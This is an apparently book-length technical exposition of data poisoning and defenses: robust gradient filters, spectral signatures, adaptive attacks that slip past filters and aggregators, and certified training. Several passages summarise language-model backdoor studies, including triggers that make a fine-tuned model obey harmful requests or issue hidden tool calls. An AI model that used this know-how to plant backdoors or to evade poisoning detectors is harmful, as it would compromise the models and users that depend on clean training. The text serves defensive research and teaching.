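Real gradients vary more in some directions than in others, so the parameter count overstates how many examples are needed at a fixed w. That number depends instead on r, the total variance over all directions divided by the largest variance in any one direction. The bound of Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia implies that about r/ε examples are enough for an error of order σ√ε. With r = 100 and ε = 1%, that is 10,000 images. But this assumes that w does not depend on the data, and the proofs that cover all reachable parameters at once need a number of examples that grows with d.

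### Poison behind the widest clean directions

A small r means that a few directions account for much of the clean variance, the situation Diakonikolas and colleagues had warned about. They suggested designing a version of Sever that could exploit such data.

Suppose the clean gradients have variance 100 along one direction a and variance 1 along all others, and that ε = 1%. The covariance bound σ² must then be 100, so the error bound σ√ε is 1 in every direction, instead of the 0.1 it would be if the variance were 1 everywhere. An adversary can place the poisoned gradients 50 units out along another direction b, which shifts the average by 0.5 and raises the variance along b to about 26. The direction of greatest variance is still a, and the poisoned gradients look ordinary along it. A filter that scores gradients along a and deletes those with the highest scores therefore deletes clean examples.

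### Fitted examples have almost no gradient

A classification network computes a probability for each class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. Let p be the list of probabilities, and let e_y be the list with 1 at the label y and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output scores is

p − e_y.

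Backpropagation computes the gradient for every parameter by multiplying the vector p − e_y by further factors, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e_y is the one-hot vector for the label. In the last layer, the gradient is (p − e_y)hᵀ, where h is the vector of the layer's input features. If the network gives a poisoned image's false label a probability of 99.9%, the length of p − e_y is at most 0.0014. For a clean image whose label gets a probability of 50%, the length is more than 0.5. Unless the other factors differ enormously, the clean image has a far larger gradient.

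Networks with many more parameters than examples can often fit every training label, including the false ones. Scores computed after training then pick out difficult clean images. In the support vector machine tests, refitting eventually exposed outliers with zero gradients, but it never exposes such outliers in a network that fits all the remaining examples after each round.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) reports a brief test that supports this reasoning. Methods from robust stochastic optimization, with Sever and robust gradient descent cited among them, could not reliably detect the poisoned images in backdoored data.

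### A backdoor can leave the clean loss unchanged

A linear model with two features shows how the theorem can hold while the attack succeeds. Clean examples have input (x₁, 0) and output x₁. The adversary adds examples with input (x₁, 1) and output x₁ + 10, so the second feature is the trigger. Least squares returns w = (1, 10), which fits all the examples exactly. Every example's gradient is zero at w, so Sever deletes nothing. The population risk at w is also zero, because clean inputs never contain the trigger, so w is an exact critical point of the population risk. Yet setting the second feature to 1 raises any prediction by 10.

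The clean loss has no curvature along the second coordinate, so the clean data do not determine that coordinate's value. In a strongly convex problem, a small gradient means w is close to the unique minimizer w*, which leaves little room for hidden behavior. A network with far more parameters than examples can have many parameter settings that give the same outputs on clean inputs but different outputs on triggered ones.

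Estimating the gradient robustly during training may not help either. Suppose the outputs have noise of variance 1, so that σ = 1, and training starts from w = (1, 0) with 1% poison. The poisoned gradients average −10 along the second coordinate, which adds about 1 to the variance along that coordinate, far below a cutoff of 12. The average gradient shifts by only 0.1, but the clean gradients don't counteract the shift, so it accumulates over many steps.

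In the same model, the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. When stochastic gradient descent uses one example per step and a step size of 0.01, each poisoned example closes about 1% of the second coordinate's remaining gap to 10, and clean examples leave that coordinate unchanged. The coordinate has covered 63% of the distance after 100 poisoned examples and 92% after 250, however many clean examples come in between.

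### How few poisoned examples are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on datasets that grew with the models from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

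The researchers trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. They measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and successful attacks caused increases above 200. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

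If the share of documents is about the same, √ε is 0.0013. Under the theorem's assumptions, poison on this scale could shift the average gradient by only about a thousandth of σ, up to constants. A bound on the average gradient is therefore almost useless for predicting whether this attack works.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The fine-tuned model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard benchmarks as one trained without poison. In a separate test, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when batches contained a high proportion of them. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps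 on poison to learn the backdoor, as the linear model does. Unlike the linear model, their language models slowly lost the backdoor when training continued on clean data.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the behavior. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 for making fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a model issue hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

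*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) limits how far the 250-document result applies. Souly and colleagues had not tested whether their backdoors survive later training. The 2026 work planted a backdoor meant to make a 4-billion-parameter model take malicious actions as an agent, then put the model through the usual later stages of training. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts when the model had 32 attempts at each. The rate was 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01%) and 1.4% with 2,500. Each setting had only one run.

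The usual checks of a model also miss backdoors in other settings. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% regardless of the number of poisoned examples. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies models that process program code. Every attack in that study reached 100% success, even at a 1% poisoning rate, and developers could end up preferring the poisoned model.

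### Filtering learned features

Once a network has fitted an image, the image's gradient is almost zero, but the image still has features, the numbers that a layer computes from it. Tran and colleagues reasoned that a network must represent the trigger strongly to give triggered images the wrong label. Their defense, spectral signatures, therefore applies the outlier score from Sever to features.

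1. Train the network on all the data.
2. For each label, compute the outlier scores of the images with that label from their features instead of their gradients.
3. Delete the highest-scoring images under each label, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
4. Retrain from scratch.

A lemma gives a condition for this to work. Let D be the distance between the average clean and the average poisoned features, and let σ² bound the variance of each group in every direction. The lemma says that the direction of greatest variance separates the groups, apart from a share ε of each, if

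D² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The proof uses the variance formula from the spectral filter, in which the poison adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between the two averages. When this far exceeds σ², the direction of greatest variance must lie close to that line. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least a fraction 1 − ε of each group lies within σ/√ε of its own average, so the groups hardly overlap if their averages are several times σ/√ε apart. Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary.

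They tested the defense on CIFAR-10 with a residual network, a common design for image recognition. The attacker took images of one class, added a small mark such as a single colored pixel, and labeled them as another class. In all three attacks shown in the table, accuracy on clean test images was 92% to 93%, with or without the backdoor.

| Attack | Poisoned images added | Triggered images misclassified before filtering | Poisoned images left after filtering | Triggered images misclassified after retraining |
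|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes labeled as birds | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| Airplanes labeled as birds | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
| Automobiles labeled as cats | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% |

The filter missed the most poisoned images where the backdoor was weakest. It still worked when the experimenters merged cats and dogs into one class to make the clean features more varied. It failed on raw pixels because the variation among ordinary images hid the trigger.

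The published measurements also show how much clean features vary in a network. For 5,000 clean bird images, the singular values imply variances of about 285, 249 and 187 in the three directions where the features vary most. Adding the poisoned airplanes shifted the average by 6.2. If there were 500 of them, as in the researchers' plots, their average was about 68 from the clean average, or four standard deviations in the direction of greatest variance. The airplanes raised the greatest variance from 285 to 473. In the cat class, the mislabeled automobiles raised it from 207 to 645.

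The lemma does not cover either case, because at this contamination it requires a distance of about eight standard deviations. Sever's stopping test would not have helped, because the variance rose by a factor of only 1.7 in one case and 3.1 in the other, below its cutoff of 12. Spectral signatures succeeded because it deletes a preset number of images regardless of the variance, but it also deletes clean images. With 500 poisoned images in one unknown class, it deletes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 15% of the training set, to remove at most 500 poisoned ones.

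The lemma's condition becomes much harder to meet as the share of poisoned data shrinks. The required distance is about 24 standard deviations at ε = 1%, and about 1,900 at the share for the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study.

### Whitening the features first

As with gradients, the direction in which features vary most may be unrelated to the poison. Suppose that clean features in one class have variance 100 along a and 1 along b, and that 5% of the images are poisoned, with features shifted by 10 along b. The variance along b rises to about 5.8, still far below the 100 along a, so spectral signatures scores the images along a and misses the poison.

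Dividing each direction by its clean standard deviation (whitening) solves this. The variances become 1 along a and 5.8 along b, and the average poisoned image scores about 91, compared with 1.3 for the average clean image. But the learner doesn't know the clean variances. If it whitens with the variances of the whole dataset, both directions have variance 1 and the poison is hidden again. It therefore needs an estimate of the clean covariance that the poison cannot distort.

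Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) built such a defense, *SPECTRE*, from robust covariance estimation. They reported that it completely removed the backdoor whenever the benchmark attacks succeeded, even where earlier methods could not find the poisoned data.

Later tests found attacks that both feature filters miss. Before SPECTRE, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) had tested spectral signatures on poisoned images whose features were hard to distinguish from those of the target class. Each test had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the experimenters specified which class the defense should search. The defense flagged 135 images per test. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, and in the best case the defense found almost half of the poisoned images.

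SPECTRE had mixed results in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which attacks a technique for compressing a training set into a few synthetic images. The defense again searched only the target class. It separated the poison well on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, another set of photographs, its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%.

Spectral scores are still used. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) computes them from each class's features as part of a defense for federated learning, in which many parties train a model together without pooling their data.

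### The cost of per-example gradients

Features also take up much less storage than gradients. At four bytes per number, the per-example gradients for 50,000 images and 10 million parameters take up 2 terabytes, while 512 features per image take up about 100 megabytes. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the gradient of a single document takes up 52 gigabytes.

As in the streaming filter, a learner can avoid storing the gradients by repeatedly multiplying a vector v by their covariance. In a network, each gradient's projection onto v is the rate at which that example's loss changes along v, and the gradient of a weighted sum of the losses gives the next v. Each repetition takes about as much computation as one or two passes over the data. Twenty repetitions per round of filtering would take about as much as a short training run, which is feasible for small networks but demanding for large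 ones.

Using only the last layer avoids most of this work, because its gradient (p − e_y)hᵀ requires no backpropagation. It also reduces the dimension d. With 64 features and 5% poison, d/ε is 1,280 for one class's features, less than the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class. But the guarantee then applies only to the last layer with its features held fixed, and the poison has already influenced those features.

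In 2021 Liu and colleagues proposed dropping examples with large loss-layer gradients during training. The loss-layer gradient is the vector p − e_y, which takes only one forward pass per example to compute. Early in training it can expose false labels, since an image whose label has a probability of 1% has a loss-layer gradient of length at least 0.99. The gradient shrinks as the network learns the false label, so if a trigger is easy to learn, poisoned images may soon have smaller loss-layer gradients than many clean ones. As with clipping, many small poisoned gradients can still add up.

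### When a backdoor leaves no spectral trace

Some backdoors may be invisible to a whole class of spectral tests. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies kernel ridge regression, which serves as a model of very wide networks. It predicts the output at a point from the outputs of similar training points, and measures the similarity of x and x′ by

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)),

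where ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades. The attacker adds m nearly identical examples at a point ζ, all with the false output y_t. At a triggered test input x₀, they change the prediction by

Δf = k(x₀, ζ) · y_t · m/(nλ + m),

where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the regularization. With nλ = 10, ten copies move the prediction about halfway to y_t if x₀ is close to ζ, and 90 copies move it 90% of the way. If nλ stays fixed as the dataset grows, only the number of copies matters. If λ stays fixed, their share matters.

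The spectral test in this analysis uses the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input rather than the parameters. The poison adds one large eigenvalue to it, of size

(r²/ℓ⁴) · (Δf)²,

where r is the distance between x₀ and ζ. With ℓ = 1, y_t = 1 and 90 copies, a triggered input at distance 1 has a prediction shift of 0.55 and an added eigenvalue of 0.30. At distance 0.1, the shift grows to 0.90 and the eigenvalue falls to 0.008. The closer the copies are to the triggered input, the better the attack works and the weaker its trace. Under a linear kernel this does not happen, because the trace grows with the effect.

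The formula omits a second curvature term, which is proportional to the remaining prediction error. In the example at distance 0.1, this term is about 0.09, which is larger than the trace. It is nearly the same in every direction, so it doesn't help identify the trigger either.

Granziol argues that trained networks create such near-copies themselves. Late in training, the last-layer features of each class tend to cluster around the class average, and those of poisoned images with the target label cluster around the target class's average. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with 1% poison, the average features of the nine other classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 from the target class's average. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8.

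This result does not prove that Sever or spectral signatures must fail, since neither uses the input Hessian. But the measured distances suggest that a feature filter would work poorly at the last layer. The clean features of the target class had a total variance of about 4.8. If the poison made up 9% of that class and was 1.4 from the class average, the lemma of Tran and colleagues would apply only if this variance were spread over at least 160 directions. Their filter took its features from an earlier layer, where the poison was at least four standard deviations from the average.

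In experiments with a 110-layer network, attacks succeeded with shares of poisoned data too small for the top eigenvector of the input Hessian to resemble the trigger. In one version of the attack, the trigger sometimes matched the second or third eigenvector better than the first, so a test of only the first could miss it.

Granziol also tests a defense that penalizes the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In the kernel model, the penalty lengthens ℓ and makes it harder for the network to fit isolated groups of examples. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 2% poison and randomly cropped and flipped images.

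| Penalty strength | Passes over the data | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 80.85% | 82.10% |
| 30,000 | 90 | 79.18% | 71.96% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 75.17% | 6.63% |
| 10,000 | 450 | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 450 | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 450 | 79.05% | 70.68% |

With shorter training, the strongest penalty nearly stopped the attack, but accuracy was about 17 percentage points below that of the undefended network of Tran and colleagues. Granziol reports that longer training improves the trade-off, but the table only partly supports this. At an attack success rate of 82%, longer training raised accuracy by 1.4 points. At the strongest penalty, it brought the backdoor back, and the final results were almost identical to those of the middle penalty after 90 passes.

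## How defenses fare against poisoners who know them

Many of the tests described so far used poison designed without regard to the defense. Such tests may overstate the protection, because an attacker who knows the defense can adjust the poison to it. Attacks designed with this knowledge are called adaptive attacks.

### What an adaptive test must grant the attacker

The attacker must know the defense's rule and its settings. In the earlier spectral filter example, an attacker who knew the cutoff could get all the outliers past the filter by moving them slightly closer to the clean gradients. The attacker must also be free to choose the poison after the defender has fixed everything else, including the number of filtering rounds and any shortcuts in the software.

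The attacker in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* also knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Real attackers often know less, but a defense that relies on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret. An attacker may even know some things better than the defender. For example, someone who wants a fake-news detector to accept every article from one website knows which articles will matter at test time.

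A fair test also specifies what share of the data the attacker controls, whether he may submit only valid examples or arbitrary gradients, and how often he may act. Most poisoners act once, before training starts, which is much harder than adjusting the poison at every step. A successful attack proves that a defense is weak under the specified limits, but a failed attack proves much less because a better one may exist.

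### Poison that looks normal to each filter

Koh and colleagues attacked five filters that delete anomalous training points. Each filter removed the 5% of each class that scored highest on one measure:

- distance from the class average,
- distance from the class average along the line between the two class averages,
- loss under a model trained on all the data,
- the part of the input that lies outside the main directions of variation, or
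- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbor.

The attacks added poison equal to 3% of the clean data and, despite the filters, raised the test error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The filters stopped all the older attacks tested.

The attacks work partly because they place poisoned points close together, so each point has near neighbors and passes the last filter. Koh and colleagues prove that this clustering need not weaken an attack on a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression. If the filter accepts a fixed convex region for each class, copies of two distinct points, one per class, can replace any set of poisoned points without increasing their number.

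The hinge loss shows why. A poisoned point inside the margin has the gradient −yx, so m such points with the same label contribute −y times the sum of their inputs. Moving all m points to their average leaves this sum unchanged. The average also lies inside the margin and the filter's convex acceptance region, so the poison has the same effect and still passes the filter.

Clustering also defeats the filter that looks for inputs outside the main directions of variation, because a large enough cluster creates a main direction of its own. The spectral filter in Sever instead removes the points that extend farthest along that direction. This helps explain why Sever limited the damage in its spam test, which used poison from Koh and colleagues' method.

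Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularization can make a model easier to poison. With the hinge loss, a poisoned point contributes to the gradient until the model fits it with enough margin, which a strongly regularized model may never do.

The tests covered only linear classifiers, and the filters ran without human review. A person might have noticed a poisoned email, because the attack produced word counts that may not correspond to readable text.

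### Poison for a single prediction

An attacker may want to change only one of a model's predictions. Gradient matching, a method Geiping and colleagues published in 2020, slightly alters correctly labeled training images to make the trained network misclassify one chosen image. The altered images still look legitimate to a human. The attacker acts only once and does not need to know the network's weights.

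The method seeks poisoned images whose average gradient g points in a similar direction to h, the gradient of the loss on the chosen image with the wrong label. A small training step −ηg changes that loss by about −η g·h, so when g and h point in similar directions, the loss falls and the network learns the wrong label. Limiting the shift of the average gradient makes each step less effective but does not stop small steps from adding up, as with backdoors.

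Later work used related techniques on image classifiers, audio classifiers and language models, according to *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025). Some of this work is defensive, with dataset owners planting harmless poison in their data so they can later check whether someone trained a model on it.

### Data poisoning and malicious gradients in convex problems

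In the theory of distributed training, dishonest machines can send any gradient at every step, while a data poisoner can only submit training examples. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) compare the two attackers over a whole training run in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*.

They study personalized federated learning, in which each user n has a local model θₙ and a server maintains a global model ρ. Training minimizes

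Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ) + λ Σₙ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²,

where Lₙ is the loss on user n's data and λ sets how strongly the local models pull the global one. At each step, user n reports the gradient 2λ(ρ − θₙ) to the server.

The theorem assumes convex losses and a constant learning rate. It also assumes that any user who supplies enough honest data eventually gets the local model that those data describe, which Farhadkhani and colleagues prove for federated versions of linear regression and classification. Under these conditions, a user can drive the global model to a chosen target by sending malicious gradients that converge, if and only if the same user can bring the model arbitrarily close to that target with a fixed dataset.

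The proof replaces the attacker's gradients with a local model, then replaces that model with data. Suppose that λ = 1, the global model has settled at 3 and the attacker keeps sending the gradient 4. A user whose local model is fixed at 1 would send the same gradient, 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. The attacker can therefore supply data instead of gradients, generating enough of it from the model 1 for the system to learn that local model.

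Impossibility results for malicious gradients also apply to poisoned data. One implies that any robust learning algorithm becomes more vulnerable as honest users' data differ more from each other. But this result is stated in terms of the number of dishonest users, not the number of poisoned examples, and assumes a dishonest user can submit as many examples as the attack requires. It therefore does not show how much damage a fixed share of poisoned examples can do.

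Farhadkhani and colleagues also built an attack of this kind, which badly distorted the global model ρ with little data. Replacing the squared distance with the plain distance ‖ρ − θₙ‖ protected against it effectively. With the squared distance, ρ is the average of all local models, so if the other local models stay fixed, one of 100 users can move ρ by 1 by shifting his own model by 100. With the plain distance, ρ is the geometric median of the local models, and each user pulls on it with a force of at most λ, however extreme his model is.

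### New poison at every training step

The equivalence does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, earlier attacks that prepared the poison only once lowered networks' accuracy only slightly, except for one that required at least 80% poison. They therefore tested a stronger poisoner, who prepares new images at every step.

The task is to classify CIFAR-10 images. The attacker sees the network's current weights and knows the update rule and the aggregator. He doesn't see the clean images in the batch but has other images from the same distribution. He adds poisoned images to every batch, up to a fixed share, and each must have valid pixel values and one of the ten labels.

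The poisoner tries to make images whose gradients imitate a malicious one. This isn't always possible, because an image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, while the gradient has one for each parameter of the network. Bouaziz and colleagues tried three malicious gradients. One reverses the average gradient, another turns it at a right angle to the clean gradient, and the third, "Little is Enough", shifts the average modestly compared with the spread of clean gradients.

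The experimenters ran each setting four times. In stochastic gradient descent with plain averaging and 1% poison, the images that imitated "Little is Enough" made training diverge in three of the four runs. The images that imitated the other two malicious gradients slowed training only slightly at that share.

They then added a defense, Multi-Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues had proposed for distributed training in 2017. For n gradients and a tolerated contamination f, Multi-Krum

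1. gives each gradient a score, the sum of its squared distances to the n(1 − f) − 2 gradients nearest to it, and
2. averages the n(1 − f) − 2 gradients with the lowest scores.

With 100 gradients and f = 10%, Multi-Krum keeps 88. The table shows the share of poisoned images whose gradients it kept at this f, averaged over all runs.

| Malicious gradient that the poison imitates | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
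|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed average | 0% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Right angle | 0% | 0.03% | 18% | 85% |
| "Little is Enough" | 92% | 91% | 97% | 87% |

At 20%, the poison exceeds the 10% that Multi-Krum tolerates, so the defense offers no protection. Below that level, it blocked most of the cruder poison but kept about nine in ten of the images that imitated the "Little is Enough" attack. At 5% poison, these images reduced accuracy drastically. Attacks that passed the filter did not always succeed, though, and Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that Multi-Krum made the network more robust overall but slightly reduced its accuracy.

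Multi-Krum keeps such poison because the poisoned gradients lie closer to the clean gradients than the clean gradients lie to each other. Suppose clean gradients have 10,000 coordinates, each with variance 1. Two clean gradients then have a squared distance of about 20,000. A poisoned gradient that lies 50 from the clean mean has a squared distance of only about 10,000 + 2,500 = 12,500 from a typical clean one, so Multi-Krum selects it ahead of the clean gradients. If 5 of 100 gradients are poisoned in this way, all in the same direction, they shift the average of the 88 selected gradients by 5 × 50/88 ≈ 2.8.

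The results do not show how well a spectral filter would work, because Multi-Krum does not check for a shared direction. In the example, the poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 50² ≈ 119 to the variance along its direction, so a filter with many gradients would detect it easily. In a batch of 100, however, the clean gradients alone have a largest variance of about 121, as the earlier small-batch example showed, so the poison is hard to detect.

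The attack was much weaker against Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Without poison, the network reached its best validation accuracy of 67.1% after 4 passes over the data. With 20% poison, the images that imitated "Little is Enough" lowered the best accuracy to 62.1% and delayed it to pass 22. In the same setup, sending malicious gradients directly lowered accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing, with only 1% contamination. Requiring the attacker to submit real images therefore protected the network trained with Adam but did not reliably protect the one trained with plain gradient descent.

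The attack was weaker still when each poisoned image had to stay closer to a real one, and stopping training early reduced the damage. A small vision transformer, a type of network usually trained with methods like Adam, was also vulnerable, but the attack needed more poison and succeeded less often.

Few real poisoners could carry out this attack. Someone who plants images on a website does not see a model's weights during training or replace the images between steps. Bouaziz and colleagues call these assumptions impractical for now. They are more realistic when a model learns continuously from its users and an attacker can obtain the current weights.

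### Corrupted updates against spectral filters

*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) presents HIDRA, an attack on the spectral filter. In earlier tests, this filter had stopped known attacks on federated learning almost completely. HIDRA assumes that the attacker controls some of the updates that clients send to the server and knows the filter and its cutoff. It aims to shrink the average update towards zero, so that the network learns little.

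HIDRA exploits the fact that practical versions of the filter split each update into blocks of 1,000 coordinates and filter each block separately. An attacker can shift the average in every block by as much as that block's cutoff allows. Practical versions use blocks because computing the exact direction of greatest variance among d-dimensional vectors from their covariance matrix takes on the order of d³ operations, or about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 coordinates.

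The shifts in different blocks are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up. Let σ² be the largest variance of clean updates in any block, and let the cutoff be 4.5σ², as in the experiments. By the variance formula used for the spectral filter, 20% contamination can shift the average of one block by up to about 0.96σ. A network with 320,000 parameters has 320 blocks, so the total shift can reach 0.96σ × √320 ≈ 17σ. The error grows with the square root of the dimension, which the filter was meant to prevent.

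In the experiments, 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, trained small image classifiers together. The table shows how many percentage points the attack lowered accuracy when the filter was used. In the last column, the attacker saw only the updates of the clients he controlled.

| Dataset | Parameters | Loss of accuracy, attacker sees all updates | Loss of accuracy, attacker sees only his own |
|---|---|---|---|
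| MNIST (digits) | 320,000 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 320,000 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,700,000 | 62 | 26 |

The filter removed none of the corrupted updates. On the clothing images, 5% malicious clients were enough to cut accuracy by more than 70 points. A filter based on a low-regret algorithm did no better than the ordinary one on the two datasets where Choudhary and colleagues could run it. Older attacks barely affected accuracy in the same setup, so testing only against them would have made the filter look more robust than it is.

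Choudhary and colleagues argue that the heavy computation that motivates the shortcut is unavoidable. They show that for certain inputs, any aggregator whose error doesn't grow with the dimension would also reveal the direction of greatest variance with little extra work. Their own experiments could have avoided the heavy computation, though, because with 100 updates the direction can be computed from the 100 × 100 table of the updates' inner products. For the largest network this takes about 17 billion multiplications, which a graphics card can do in about a second.

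*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents RandEigen, a faster filter whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of values in the updates. Its error bound doesn't depend on the dimension. It ran about 15 times as fast as the earlier filter with 1,000 coordinates and more than 300 times as fast with more than 8,000. RandEigen's random choices also mitigate attacks that place poison just below a fixed cutoff.

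Faster filtering makes blocks unnecessary, but the error may still depend on the dimension when there are few updates. Suppose that 100 clean updates vary equally in 320,000 directions, with variance 1 in each. Their largest measured variance is about 17 in a block of 1,000 coordinates and about 3,300 over all coordinates, so the filter needs a higher cutoff to avoid deleting clean updates. At 20% contamination, the largest possible shift falls only from about 78 with blocks to about 61 without them. The improvement may be larger for real updates, which vary more in some directions than in others.

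HIDRA corrupts whole updates, which each client computes over several passes through its own data. A poisoner who can only submit examples has less control, so HIDRA does not test how well Sever would protect a deep network against poisoned examples designed to defeat it. Sever's own adaptive test, on the drug data, used a linear model.

### Clipping with added noise

An attacker who knows a filter's cutoff knows exactly how much poison will pass, but randomness can make that limit less certain. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) considers a defense that clips each example's gradient and adds random noise to the average. Learners also use this procedure to provide differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one training example.

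The noise gives a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything except the noise. Suppose a learner clips each gradient to length 1, uses batches of 1,000 and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 to every coordinate of the average. Replacing one example changes the average by at most 0.002, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. If the example appears in 100 batches, the effects combine to at most √100 × 0.1 = 1 standard deviation. The probability of any outcome differs by at most 38 percentage points between two Gaussian distributions that far apart. The same limit applies to the trained model, so replacing the example changes the probability of a working backdoor by at most 38 percentage points.

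The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. With 100 of them in separate batches, the combined effect can reach 10 standard deviations, which raises the limit on the change in probability to almost 100 percentage points. The noise also hinders training. In a network with a million parameters, the noise vector in this example has a length of about 20, while the clipped average is never longer than 1.

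### Certificates for trained networks

The certificates of Bose and colleagues hold for any attack of a given kind, but they cover only linear models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024, revised June 2026) provides certificates for neural networks. These hold against an attacker who knows the data, the starting parameters and the order of the batches, and who may poison up to n examples in every batch.

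The method leaves the training algorithm unchanged and tracks an interval for each parameter that contains every value the attacker could cause.

1. Start with intervals of width zero at the initial parameters.
2. For each batch, bound every coordinate of the average gradient from above and below, over all parameters in the intervals and all allowed ways to poison n examples.
3. Move the ends of each interval by the steps that these bounds allow, and continue with the next batch.
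4. After training, check each test input. If the network predicts the same class for all parameters in the intervals, no allowed poison can change that prediction.

If the attacker can add arbitrary examples, the learner must also clip the gradients, because otherwise the bounds in step 2 would be infinite. Training typically takes less than twice as long when the intervals are tracked.

The bounds can be far wider than the range of estimates an attacker can produce. Suppose that a learner estimates a mean with the loss ½(w − z)², a step size of 0.1 and batches of 100, and that an attacker may change one example per batch by up to 2. Each batch average then moves by at most 0.02, and the estimate stays within 0.02 of its clean value. The interval method bounds the old value of w and the gradient separately, so it ignores that a larger w has a larger gradient and is therefore reduced more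 by the update. Its interval has a width of 0.04 × (1.1ᵗ − 1) after t steps, which is 0.06 after 10 steps and 4.7 after 50, while the true width is at most 0.04.

The same problem affects neural networks, where the method also assumes the worst poison for every parameter at once, which no single attack could achieve. Useful certificates therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. The bounds weaken further with depth and, in the tests, with width. They are also weaker for tasks with many classes than for regression or two-class problems.

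Sosnin and colleagues tested networks of modest size. Their network for predicting household electricity use had one hidden layer of 50 units and used batches of 10,000 examples. Another test used MNIST digits, reduced to 32 features each, with an attacker who flips labels. An existing certificate did better than their interval method at every number of flips. It splits the training data into 3,000 separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote among them. A flipped label can change only one vote, so if 2,000 models vote for "7" and 1,000 for "1", the attacker must flip at least 500 labels to change the result. This requires storing 3,000 models, while the interval method needs only one.

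Sosnin and colleagues also certified the fine-tuning of a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. The network had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, and fine-tuning changed only the 100-unit layer. Each batch contained 6,000 scans, half from a disease that was missing from the earlier training. When the attacker could change only labels, the certified accuracy stayed above the accuracy before fine-tuning until about 600 labels per batch were wrong, which is 10% of the batch and 20% of the scans of the new disease. The certificates were weaker when the attacker could also change the scans.

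Backdoors were harder to certify because the attacker can also alter the test input. Changes of 0.009 to a scan at test time pushed the certified accuracy below 50% even with no poisoned training data.

In the largest test, the network predicted steering angles from road images, and fine-tuning changed only its last layers, which had 100, 50 and 10 units. The certified error rose with the number of poisoned labels and with how far the attacker could change each one. As with the scans, the earlier layers stayed fixed, so the certificate assumes that nobody had poisoned their training data.

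*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2026) puts certificates against poisoning in one framework with differential privacy and unlearning, the removal of an example's influence from a trained model. All three concern how much a trained model can change when some of its training data change.
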